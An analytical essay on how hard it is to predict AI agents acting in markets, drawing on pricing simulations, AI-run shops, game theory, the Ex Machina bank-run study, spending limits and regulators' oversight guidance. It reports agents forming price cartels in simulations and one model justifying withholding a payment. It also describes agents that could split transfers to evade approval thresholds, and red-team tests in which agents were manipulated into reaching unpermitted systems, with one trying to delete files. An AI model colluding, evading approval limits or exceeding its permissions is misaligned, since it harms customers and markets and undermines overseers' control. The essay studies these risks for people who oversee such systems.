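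The researchers then let agents keep running after their energy ran out. Agents made only 1 transfer, compared with 41 in four comparable worlds, which suggests that they had shared energy to keep others running. Almost all of the drop came from the two GPT worlds. The DeepSeek agents had made hardly any transfers before the change, and responded mainly by making more promises about who would get work. A score on hacking exercises might have predicted how much energy these agents would earn, but not that the GPT agents would share it while the DeepSeek agents bargained over jobs.

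### Are these markets too artificial?

The pricing experiments have a few sellers, steady demand and no new competitors, whereas in real markets customers change their minds and high prices attract other firms. The instructions can also suggest how the agent should behave. An agent told that only its bank balance counts might reasonably conclude that its testers want ruthlessness, particularly if it knows that the customers aren't real. Fable 5 justified withholding a payment on those grounds.

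The wording of agents' instructions affects the results. Fish and colleagues found that agents charged less when their instructions included a reminder that lower prices usually increase sales, though prices stayed above the competitive level. Zhang and Shang removed the instruction to survive from four worlds and found that agents helped each other about as much as before. The profit target can't fully explain the Arena cartels either, because Opus 5.5 had the same kind of target as Opus 5 and refused to collude. Opus 5.5 faced different opponents, however, so the comparison isn't perfect.

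Petrol stations provide the best field evidence on prices. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of users, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set prices. Stations with no local competitor didn't raise their margins after adopting the software. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. This is what one would expect if the software weakened competition, and better judgement of demand alone would not easily explain it. But the study can't show whether the programs learned to punish price cuts, and the programs weren't language models.

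The field evidence on agents that run whole businesses is recent and comes mostly from Andon Labs. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the company's vending machines led to AI-run stores and cafes within a year. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports on a San Francisco shop where an agent called Luna got $100,000, a credit card and instructions to make a profit. The shop has sales but no profit yet. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs prompted it to look for the policy.

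In July another employee opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded "no issue". Luna was then running on Fable 5, which had formed cartels in 9 of 12 simulations. An agent can be lenient with staff and hard on competitors, as people can, but someone who had read only about the cartels would have expected a much harsher manager. Luna also had real employees and human supervisors, so its conduct may depend on the setting as much as on the model.

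Real customers expose mistakes that a simulation may leave out. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has models invent businesses and compete for real profits, and eight of the businesses it lists had lost between $18 and $503 each. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reports that Mona, an agent running a Stockholm cafe, eliminated food waste in the summer by no longer ordering pastries and other fresh food. By November, Andon Labs had moved Mona to a newer model, but the display case was still empty and lunch customers were walking out.

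## Many AI agents in one market

A treasurer could know everything about the company's own cash agent and still be unable to forecast what it will do on a bad morning in the market, because its best choice depends on what the other investors' agents do. Even if everyone knows what every agent can do and what its goals are, the joint result can remain unpredictable, and this can happen with only two agents.

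### One fund, two outcomes

Two companies have each put £100 into a small fund, and each has a cash agent that is set to maximize its company's money. If both agents hold, the fund's loans pay off and each company gets £105. If both withdraw, the fund has to sell its loans in a hurry and each company gets £80. If only one withdraws, its company gets £100 back and the other gets £60. Each cell of the table gives the payment to A's company and then to B's.

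| | B holds | B withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 105, 105 | 60, 100 |
| A withdraws | 100, 60 | 80, 80 |

If B holds, A does better by holding, since 105 is more than 100. If B withdraws, A does better by withdrawing, since 80 is more than 60. The same is true of B. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria in which each agent makes a definite choice, one where both hold and one where both withdraw. In a Nash equilibrium, neither agent could gain by changing only its own action.

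What A should do depends on p, the probability it gives to B holding. Its expected payments are

holding: 105p + 60(1 − p) = 60 + 45p

withdrawing: 100p + 80(1 − p) = 80 + 20p

These are equal when 25p = 20, so holding is better when p is above 0.8. An agent will withdraw if it is 79% sure the other will hold, and hold if it is 81% sure.

More skill doesn't tell A what p should be. B is making the same calculation, so A's estimate depends on what B expects A to do, which depends on what B thinks A expects, and so on. (There is also a third equilibrium, in which each agent holds at random 80% of the time, but a slight change in either agent's expectations would tip both towards one of the other two.)

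Economists commonly use two rules to predict which equilibrium players will choose. Under the first, players choose the equilibrium that pays everyone most, which here means holding. Under the second, each player chooses the action that pays more on average if the other is equally likely to hold or withdraw. At p = 0.5, withdrawing pays £90 on average and holding pays £82.50, so a player following this rule withdraws. Both rules are sensible, and a highly capable agent could follow either. If A follows one and B the other, the company whose agent holds gets £60.

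### When the other agent is a copy

Agent A has another clue about p if both companies bought the same model and gave it the same instructions, because B is then a copy of A. Philosophers disagree about what A should do with this information.

Causal decision theory tells an agent to judge an action by what it would bring about. A's choice has no effect on B's, so A should form a view about B and hold only if p is at least 0.8. Evidential decision theory tells an agent to judge an action by what it should expect on learning that it had taken it. If A holds, that is evidence that its copy is holding too. If the two agents make the same choice with probability q, the expected payments are

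holding: 105q + 60(1 − q) = 60 + 45q

withdrawing: 80q + 100(1 − q) = 100 − 20q

Holding is best if q is at least 8/13, or about 0.62. An evidential agent certain of matching its copy would compare £105 with £80 and hold.

Under causal decision theory, the copies could both hold or both withdraw. If A notices that it is inclined to hold, it can infer that B probably is too, which makes holding the right choice. If A is inclined to withdraw, similar reasoning makes withdrawing right. A treasurer who knew that both agents were causal reasoners therefore couldn't predict from that alone whether they would hold or withdraw.

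The theories' predictions differ more sharply if an agent that withdraws alone gets £110 instead of £100. Withdrawing is then better whatever the other agent does, so the game is a prisoners' dilemma. Two agents that follow causal decision theory both withdraw and get £80 each, although they would have got £105 each if both had held. Copies that follow evidential decision theory hold if they expect to make the same choice at least two-thirds of the time.

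David Lewis connected this situation with Newcomb's problem in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). In Newcomb's problem, a person can take or leave a visible $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in a closed box for that person if it predicted that they would leave the $1,000. In Lewis's version of the prisoners' dilemma, two people are each offered $1,000, and each gets $1 million only if the other refuses. If the other person resembles you enough, their choice serves as a prediction of yours. With these sums, a slight resemblance is enough for evidential reasoning to favour refusing, because the chance that you both choose the same way only has to be above 50.05%. Lewis thought that one should take the $1,000, because refusing it can't cause the million to appear.

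A model's capability may give some indication of which decision theory it favours. *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) includes some questions with an uncontroversial right answer and others on which decision theorists disagree. Models' attitudes varied considerably, but those that did better on the questions with right answers tended to lean more towards evidential decision theory. Each model's attitudes were also fairly consistent across different types of question.

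This is one of the few cases in which ability seems to predict a disposition, but it is a weak basis for a forecast. The association is among models that are now at least two years old, and it concerns their answers to puzzles rather than their decisions about money. A cash agent that reasons evidentially would also need to believe that the other investors resemble it. If it shares the fund with one copy of itself and forty human treasurers, its choice is evidence about what very few of them will do.

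A record of how copies behave might matter more than the agent's decision theory. If the supplier finds that copies hold on 90% of staged mornings and vary randomly from run to run, A learns nothing more about B from its own choice. Both theories then use p = 0.9 and recommend holding. If the figure were 70%, both would recommend withdrawing. But the supplier couldn't safely publish either figure as a forecast, because copies that read 70% would all withdraw and copies that read 90% would all hold, making the published figure wrong.

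Agents might also be able to read each other's code. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a 2004 result by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, who showed that this can make cooperation an equilibrium even in a prisoners' dilemma played only once. For example, each company could submit a program that holds if the other program is identical to it and otherwise withdraws. If both companies do this, both programs hold and each company earns £105. A company that instead submitted a program that always withdraws would get £80, so it has no reason to cheat.

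This would be hard to arrange with today's cash agents. Companies mostly rent their models and can't show anybody the code, and they have reasons to keep their instructions private. A rule that requires an exact match would also cause a run if one company corrected a spelling mistake in its instructions.

### Errors that do not cancel out

Using copies can also cause trouble when nobody is thinking about anyone else's choice. Imagine that each investor's agent estimates how much the fund will lose on its loans, and that the price of a share in the fund reflects the average estimate. Each agent's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of n estimates is

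σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

This follows from summing the agents' errors. The agents' own variances contribute nσ² to the variance of the sum, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of agents contributes ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error. The table shows the share of a single agent's variance that remains after averaging.

| Number of agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
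| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 64% |
| 100 | 1% | 20.8% | 60.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 20.1% | 60.0% |

When the correlation between agents' errors (ρ) is 0.6, averaging the estimates of a thousand agents still leaves 60% of the variance of a single agent's error, and the first ten agents account for nearly all of the reduction. Averaging all thousand is about as accurate as averaging 1.7 independent agents.

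Hadfield and Koh explain that prices can still reflect what people want when AI agents buy for them and sometimes misjudge their preferences, provided that each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. But if many agents favour the same marketplace, or somebody manipulates them in the same way, the mistakes affect prices no matter how many agents there are.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of benchmark results, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models that picked among the wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer agreed more, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different developers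 had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable.

That 60% is a rate of agreement, so it can't simply replace ρ in the formula. But if errors do become more alike as models improve, better agents may not produce a better market. Suppose a new generation of models cuts each agent's variance from 1 to 0.5, while the correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.6. In a large market, the variance of the average stays at 0.3 (0.3 × 1 before the change and 0.6 × 0.5 after it), even though every agent has improved.

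Different instructions and data could also make companies' agents act less alike than their models' exam answers suggest, while reading the same news could make them act more alike. In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to try to measure how alike agents act more directly, by having language models manage portfolios in a simulated market. The researchers plan to compare the models with agents that follow simple rules, and to study what makes the models' behaviour correlated and whether they amplify market stress. The project was still under way in June 2026.

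### Following the agents ahead

Agents that start with independent information can lose the benefit of it by watching one another. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes how this happens in a model where people face the same decision one after another. Each person has a private clue and sees what earlier people chose, but not the clues behind those choices.

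In this version of the fund example, the agents decide in turn whether to hold or withdraw. They should hold if the fund is sound and withdraw if it is unsound. The two are equally likely at the start, and each agent's clue is right 70% of the time. One agent's withdrawal does not harm the others, so it matters to them only as evidence about whether the fund is sound.

The first agent follows its clue. If the second agent's clue agrees with the first agent's choice, the second agent makes the same choice. If its clue disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced, so the second agent tosses a coin. After two agents have chosen, either both have picked the first option, both have picked the second, or they have picked different ones.

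| First two choices | How it happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | Two right clues (0.49), or a right clue, a wrong clue and a lucky toss (0.105) | 0.595 |
| Both wrong | Two wrong clues (0.09), or a wrong clue, a right clue and an unlucky toss (0.105) | 0.195 |
| One of each | The clues differ and the second agent follows its own | 0.21 |

Suppose a third agent has seen two withdrawals but has a clue that the fund is sound. The probability that the two agents ahead are right is still 57%, so it withdraws too. It would have withdrawn whatever its clue, so its choice gives the fourth agent no new information. The fourth agent and every agent after it are therefore in the same position as the third. If the first two agents made different choices, their evidence cancels out, and the next two are in the position the first two were in.

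The chance that a queue eventually locks into the wrong choice is 0.195/(0.595 + 0.195), or about 25%. About 96% of queues have locked into one choice or the other after four agents. A single agent acting on its own clue would be wrong 30% of the time, so a queue of a thousand does only slightly better than one agent. A majority vote of 101 agents that hadn't watched each other would almost never be wrong.

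More capable agents do better in this model. If each clue were right 90% of the time, the queue would lock into the wrong choice about 6% of the time. But the improvement comes almost entirely from the accuracy of the first few agents, because the rest ignore their own clues.

Bikhchandani and colleagues also point out that cascades are fragile. Everyone can work out that a cascade rests on only a few clues, so a little public news may reverse it. If all the investors hold for a long time, that is therefore only weak evidence that each of them found the fund sound. In a real fund, agents have a second reason to follow a withdrawal, because it leaves less for those who stay.

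### Thirty AI investors in a simulated fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper that the European Central Bank published in May 2026, tested how AI agents play a larger version of the withdrawal game. The fund has 50 investors with one share each. Twenty of them never leave, and AI agents decide for the other 30. An investor that leaves gets 1, but the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay it. If W investors leave, each of those that stay gets

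(50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W) × 2θ

where θ measures how strong the fund's investments are. When θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody leaves, 1 if 20 investors leave, and about 0.79 if all 29 of the other active investors leave. Everybody staying and everybody leaving are therefore both equilibria. Below a θ of 0.5, leaving is best whatever the others do, and above about 0.77, staying is.

The researchers used two kinds of AI investor. One was a Q-learning program, which learns by trial and error and was trained for 500,000 rounds. Calvano and colleagues used the same kind of program to set prices. The other was R1, a DeepSeek language model that reasons before it answers. Each language-model investor was a separate run of R1 with the same description of the game, including the formula.

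When a single AI investor of either kind made the only active decision, it mostly did what theory recommends, leaving when θ was below about 0.5 and staying when it was above. Testing the investors one at a time would have given little reason to distinguish the two kinds.

In groups of 30 they behaved quite differently. The Q-learning investors all left when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. Staying becomes worthwhile at that value for an investor that expects each of the others to decide by tossing a coin. The investors followed this pattern in every round of training, so an observer who knew θ could have predicted their choices well.

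The language-model investors agreed with one another when θ was very low or very high, but split in between. Anand and colleagues had another language model read the investors' reasoning at θ = 0.55. Some investors expected the rest to choose the outcome best for everybody, and stayed. Others expected the rest to play it safe, thought the rest were equally likely to stay or leave, or prepared for the worst. All of these investors left.

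The investors made different choices even though they calculated the payoffs almost perfectly. In a version of the game where the fund could default, the researchers extracted from each investor's reasoning its estimate of how many investors would have to leave to make leaving worthwhile. At a θ of 0.55, the average estimate was 13.6 and the correct answer was 13.3. At other values, the estimates were almost exactly right. The investors also had the same goal and the same information, but their choices differed because they had different expectations of one another.

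The investors were also copies of one model, which Anand and colleagues had set to vary its answers as little as possible. Tiny numerical differences between runs were still enough to change the reasoning. One copy's behavior may therefore predict another's much less well than the philosophers' examples assume, at least when the problem has several reasonable solutions. The beliefs that the researchers identified don't include the evidential one that the others will do the same because they are copies, though the investors weren't told in their instructions that they were copies.

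### How default and vague information changed the results

In the version with default, investors that stay share a return of 2 with probability θ and get nothing otherwise. The average return is unchanged, so an investor that cares only about averages should behave as before. The language-model investors did, but the Q-learning investors withdrew far too much, even when the fund was so strong that staying was best whatever the others did.

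Anand and colleagues explain this by the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's cat, which gets burned once and never sits on any stove again. Whenever an investor stays and the fund defaults, the program multiplies its estimate of the value of staying by 0.9. If θ is 0.8 and nobody leaves, the correct estimate is 1.6. Five defaults in a row would reduce it to 0.94, which is less than the certain 1 from leaving. Only about one in 3,000 sets of five rounds would all be defaults, but the program runs for many thousands of rounds. After such a run, it stays only when it experiments at random, which it does less and less often, so its estimate may never be corrected, as with Dou and colleagues' cautious traders. The actual value of staying also falls as more investors leave. The investors reliably kept their money in the fund only when default was impossible.

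The researchers then hid θ and gave each investor its own slightly inaccurate reading of it. This made the language-model investors more predictable. Every investor whose reasoning the researchers analysed at a θ of 0.55 now expected the others to leave if their readings fell below some cutoff, and based its own choice on that. Sixteen left and 14 stayed, this time because their readings differed. Across the range of θ, the language-model investors' withdrawals closely matched game theory's predictions. But the Q-learning investors withdrew more than predicted when the readings were less precise.

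Surprisingly, vaguer information makes a crowd easier to forecast. When investors all see an exact figure, they can't tell from the problem what the others will expect. But an investor that gets a bad private reading can infer that others probably did too, which gives them all a common way to reason. A fund manager's decision about how much to publish about the fund's cash might therefore affect the investors' agents in ways the manager wouldn't guess from how any one agent reads a notice.

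These results are good evidence that the type of AI can determine how a group behaves, but weaker evidence about any particular market. The researchers used one language model, now more than a year old, and ran it three times at each setting. The investors each decided once, all at the same moment, using an exact formula for their payoffs. A cash agent would have to work out something like that formula from a long notice, while watching money leave. However, the language-model results stayed broadly the same when Anand and colleagues removed the financial context from the instructions, so the findings don't depend on one particular wording.

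### Small differences, large runs

Hadfield and Koh argue that even small differences between how people and AI agents behave can be "magnified in equilibrium", because every agent responds to the others. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave an extreme example in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using a crowd that might riot. The same example works equally well with a fund.

A hundred agents have money in the fund. The first withdraws regardless of what the others do, the second withdraws once one agent has left, the third once two have left, and so on up to the last, which waits for 99. All of them withdraw. If the second agent's trigger is two departures instead of one, the first agent still leaves, but nobody else has a reason to follow, so the other 99 stay. This change raises the average trigger by 0.01. No realistic test of individual agents could detect it, and a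 reporter who saw only the outcomes would probably call the first group panicky and the second calm.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that nobody can deduce from its individual components. Granovetter's example doesn't quite meet that definition, since anyone with the full list of triggers can easily calculate the result. In practice, nobody has the list, because companies write their agents' instructions privately and change them without telling the fund. The game with two agents is harder to predict, because even a perfectly accurate list of the agents' abilities and goals would also need to include what each agent expects of the other.

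Hadfield and Koh found relatively little research on what language models believe about others' beliefs, and few tests of how agents perform in groups. *Ex Machina* has since provided some of the missing evidence, for one model in one kind of game.

### The Bank of England's assessment

The Bank of England became more worried about such interactions during 2026. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, according to *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He named herding as a potential risk. In a 2026 letter to the same parliamentary committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank said that risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms planned to use more advanced AI.

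In June Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that agents could amplify volatility if they responded alike to the same prompts or triggers. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reports that she thought this especially likely if the agents' objectives drifted from their original goals. In November Hall gave a more detailed warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Liquidity means the willingness of some traders to keep buying and selling when others need to trade. If the agents that normally buy all stop at once, a fund that has to sell its loans quickly will get much less for them.

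The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 says that recent incidents illustrate how hard it is to align and control "both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics". It adds that common technologies and providers are deepening the connections between financial firms. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee thinks that if many agents react to similar information, deposits and investments could move faster, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond. The committee thinks this could happen even if each agent pursues the objective its owner intended.

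That last claim is the most relevant to prediction, and the withdrawal game supports it. Both agents in the game pursue their companies' goals, yet they can still end up with £80 each when £105 was available. A regulator that checked each agent separately and found it competent and loyal could still approve agents that together cause a run.

It is less clear how soon any of this will matter. The committee considers the current use of agents in systemically important functions limited. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders interviewed in the same month thought agents were a long way from replacing them, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an interest in giving that answer, but it is consistent with the low autonomy that firms reported in the October survey. The Bank's warnings are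 forecasts about agents with more authority than most have now.

### People herd too

People can start a run without AI agents. According to the Federal Reserve's 2023 review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, the bank's customers withdrew more than $40 billion in one day that March, and its managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. Many of those customers knew one another and read the same messages. To establish that AI agents make markets more dangerous, one would have to compare them with the investors they replace, as well as showing that they can start runs.

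Some evidence in this comparison favours the agents. The language-model investors in *Ex Machina* did not withdraw merely because default was possible, and they disagreed, so some stayed in the fund when others left. If θ is 0.6 and only ten investors leave, those that stay get about 1.13, more than the ten got. Anand and colleagues conclude that language-model reasoning improves stability but makes outcomes harder to predict. A central bank might accept that trade-off, but it would not help a treasurer who needs to forecast a single morning.

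Using different models might also steady a market. Suppose half of the agents in a large market use one supplier's model and half use another's. If errors have a correlation of 0.6 between agents with the same supplier and 0.2 between agents with different suppliers, the average correlation is 0.4. The variance of the agents' average estimate is then 40% of a single agent's, compared with 60% if they all used the same supplier. This benefit depends on the suppliers' models making different mistakes, and Kim and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that the most accurate models do.

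Variety among agents is less reliable protection against a run than against a wrong price. Independent errors in an estimate tend to cancel, but one agent's decision to hold does not cancel another's withdrawal. In the game with two agents, the companies receive £160 between them whether one agent withdraws or both do, and £210 only if both hold. In Granovetter's example, the run spreads to everybody because the agents have different triggers. If the other 99 agents had all waited for 50 departures, the first agent would have left alone, but a shock large enough to drive out 50 agents would then have emptied the fund at once. Darius and colleagues also include chaotic markets among the risks of combining different kinds of agent, in a scenario about trading electricity.

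Speed is probably a better reason than herding to expect worse runs from AI agents than from people. The run on Silicon Valley Bank took most of a day, and its managers had a night to look for help. Agents that check a fund's cash every minute could complete a run before the treasurer had read the first alert.

A fund manager who wanted to forecast a run could ask investors what would make their agents withdraw, but the investors have a reason not to answer. If one investor reveals that its agent will withdraw when the fund's cash falls to £25 million, every other investor has a reason to withdraw at £26 million.

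## Control of systems that others depend on

A fund manager can limit how much money leaves the fund in a day even if they can't learn what would make investors' agents withdraw. Similarly, the treasurer can limit what the cash agent is able to do without knowing whether it will hold or withdraw. Such limits can allow them to predict the possible harm even if they can't predict the agents' choices.

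### How limits make harm predictable

Suppose the company's payment software lets the agent move at most £2 million a day, and only between the company's own bank account and three approved funds. The most that the company can lose through bad transfers is then

L × T × d

where L is the daily limit, T is the number of days before somebody notices and stops the agent, and d is the largest share of the money that a transfer can lose. If the treasurer checks the account every three days, and a failed fund would still repay 90% of what it holds, the maximum loss is £2 million × 3 × 0.1, or £600,000. The agent could be careless, reckless or working for a thief, and the maximum would be the same.

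The company can lower any of the three numbers. If the software could also send money to strangers' accounts, the company could lose the full amount of every transfer, up to £6 million. The list of approved funds cuts that maximum by nine-tenths, to £600,000. Checking every day would cut it further, to £200,000. A delay before each transfer goes through has a similar effect, because it gives the treasurer time to cancel.

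The treasurer still needs one forecast, that a failed fund would repay 90%, and this could be wrong in a severe crisis. But many funds have failed before, so it is probably easier to estimate what a failed fund would repay than to predict what a new AI agent will do.

The formula covers only money that the agent moves. If all £10 million is in a failing fund, an agent limited to £2 million a day needs five days to withdraw it. If the fund stops paying after two days, £6 million is stuck. The company could avoid this by lifting the limit on transfers back to its own account, but that would be bad for the fund's other investors, because the money could then leave all at once.

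### Where limits fail

Many companies would have a person approve large transfers. But if the cash agent needs approval only above £100,000, it can move the whole £10 million in 100 transfers of £100,000 each without anyone's approval. The agent might do this without trying to evade the rule. If small transfers go through immediately and large ones wait for the treasurer, splitting a large transfer is the quickest way to do its job.

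A limit on the total that the account can move in any 24 hours would prevent this. If the count restarted at midnight instead, the agent could move £2 million at 11.59 pm and another £2 million two minutes later. If the limit applied to each agent and not to the account, a company with five agents could lose £10 million in a day.

Limits also have to work automatically if the system is fast. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected the limit to any software that would enforce it. An SEC rule already required brokers to block orders that would exceed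 their preset limits, but it didn't prevent the loss.

A withdrawal limit that protects one company may be useless when many companies act together. Suppose again that ten companies each hold £10 million in a fund that has £30 million in cash. If each company's agent can withdraw £2 million a day, together they can take £20 million on the first day and use up the cash by the middle of the second. Keeping total withdrawals to £5 million a day would require every company to accept a limit of £500,000 a day. No company has a reason to do this alone, because the others could still use up the cash and it would get less of its own money out.

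The fund sees every withdrawal, so it can set a limit on the total itself. But investors who can see the limit approaching have a reason to withdraw before it applies. A 2014 US rule let some money market funds charge a fee or suspend withdrawals once the assets they could turn into cash within a week fell below 30% of the total. The SEC later concluded that this threshold had encouraged investors to withdraw in March 2020, and abolished the arrangement in 2023. Agents that check a fund's figures every minute would probably be better than people at withdrawing just before a limit applies.

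### What limits and instructions leave out

A company can keep adding limits, but it can't write one for every situation. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what each side must do in every situation. Nearly every contract is incomplete, because people can't foresee everything and courts can't check everything that people do foresee. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that the goals people give to AI systems are incomplete for similar reasons.

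Employers manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill many of the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. Nobody has mentioned the vase in its path, so the robot has no reason to avoid it. A worker with the same instructions would walk around the vase, because she knows what her employer would want and what might happen to her if she broke it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need a way to draw on these shared rules.

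This looks easier than it did in 2018 because language models have learned a lot about such rules from human writing. The cash agent could probably explain why it shouldn't delay 300 people's wages to earn another day's interest. But Claudius, the agent that ran Anthropic's office shop, kept offering discounts even though it could explain what was wrong with them.

Precise rewards can make the gaps worse. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that if a worker has two tasks and the employer can measure only one, a strong reward for that task can draw effort away from the other. The company can measure the interest the cash agent earns every day, but it sees the value of caution only in a crisis. So it may do better to reward the agent weakly for interest, or not at all, than to keep refining the reward.

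Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that the owner of an asset is whoever has the right to decide what the contracts leave open. The company owns the bank account, so it can overrule the cash agent or switch it off. How much this protects the company depends on whether it could bear the consequences of doing so.

### The cost of switching off

Suppose a system has a probability p of failing if it keeps running. If stopping it would prevent the failure, stopping pays when

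p > S/F

where S is the cost of stopping and F is the cost of a failure. If a failure would cost £100 million and stopping costs £1 million, stopping pays above a 1% chance of failure. If other firms come to depend on the system and stopping costs £50 million, the bar rises to 50%. An operator who simply compared the expected costs would then leave running a system that had a 40% chance of failing.

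This comparison exaggerates the effect in one respect. A failure usually interrupts the service too, so it becomes more expensive as more people depend on the system. If a failure causes £99 million of damage in addition to the interruption, the bar is S/(S + £99 million), which still rises, but more slowly.

| Cost of stopping | Bar if a failure always costs £100 million | Bar if a failure costs £99 million plus the interruption |
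|---|---|---|
| £1 million | 1% | 1% |
| £20 million | 20% | 17% |
| £50 million | 50% | 34% |
| £500 million | Stopping never pays | 83% |

A higher threshold for stopping requires a much clearer warning. Suppose the operator normally puts the chance of failure at 1 in 1,000. If the threshold is a 1% chance of failure, a warning sign justifies stopping when it is about ten times as likely before a failure as at other times. If the threshold is 50%, the sign has to be about 1,000 times as likely. Early warnings are rarely so clear, and OpenAI missed the significance of those it had before the attack on Hugging Face.

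The person who can stop the system may also face different costs from everyone else. Suppose the cash agent's supplier would pay the whole £1 million cost of stopping it but only £5 million of a £100 million failure. Stopping would save the supplier money on average only if the chance of failure were above 20%, but it would save money for everyone combined at any chance above 1%.

Stopping a system can itself do harm if nobody has planned what happens next. If the treasurer switches off the cash agent on Thursday while the wages are in the fund, somebody has to know how to withdraw them by Friday. During Knight Capital's 45-minute trading failure, its engineers removed new software from seven servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse.

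A company can make stopping cheaper by maintaining a fallback, such as a cash reserve and two employees who practise running the payroll by hand. Suppose the company gets a warning one year in ten that there is a 20% chance of a £100 million failure. If stopping costs £50 million, the company won't stop, and it loses an average of £2 million a year. If the fallback reduces the cost of stopping to £5 million, the company stops, at an average cost of £500,000 a year. The fallback is therefore worth up to £1.5 million a year, but it looks like waste in the nine years out of ten without a warning. A company under pressure to cut costs may well get rid of it, and the employees' skills will fade without practice.

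In *Agents of change*, a speech from June, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England raises the idea of fallbacks for the whole financial system (Breeden, 2026). She asks whether important firms should have to keep completely separate backup systems or be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from nothing. She also suggests systems that would let one institution take over another's basic functions, citing a Ukrainian banking programme launched in 2022. She proposes these measures as protection against cyberattacks, but they would also make it easier to switch off an AI system that firms had stopped trusting.

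### What authorities have proposed

The most detailed international proposals come from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. It published a draft for comment on 10 June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. According to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral (2026), the FSB was concerned that agents could depart from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to intervene quickly.

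The draft of the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) contains 12 practices for financial firms, with extra suggestions for agents. Firms could require one or two people to approve transactions above a set value, keep agents from using payment systems directly, and record everything agents do. They could also give each agent only the permissions its task needs, and restrict its contact with other agents until the firm is confident that it is safe. The draft's "kill switches" range from shutting a system down completely to handing its work back to people in stages, which would suit the cash agent better because the company still has to pay wages after switching it off.

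The FSB strengthened its advice on agents in the final version. It advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. Such triggers could work better than a threshold based only on value, which an agent can get around by splitting transfers, but only if they count the total. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and warned that agents may interpret goals in unexpected ways. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's vase example supports dropping the suggestion, because a manager who thinks of an agent as an employee may assume that it will respect unstated rules.

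The FSB's advice draws partly on firms' own tests. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case from the FSB's final report in which testers at a large life insurer manipulated agents into trying to reach systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the report also notes that agents' actions and abilities can change when they get new tools or prompts. A firm would then have to review any approval triggers it had set for the old version of an agent.

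Breeden considers relying on human approval for all agent actions "unlikely to be realistic". If an agent made 2,000 payments a day and each took two minutes to review, checking them all would keep about nine people busy. If one payment in 1,000 were wrong, each reviewer would see an error about once a week, after approving roughly a thousand correct payments, and could easily stop reading carefully.

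The FSB's draft recommends investigating people who approve everything without changes. That is sensible, but a careful reviewer would also approve 99.9% of these payments. A firm could tell careful reviewers from careless ones by secretly including some payments it knows are wrong. Adding a second reviewer helps only if the two work independently. If each misses 20% of wrong payments, together they will miss 4%, but if the second trusts the first to have checked, they could miss close to 20%.

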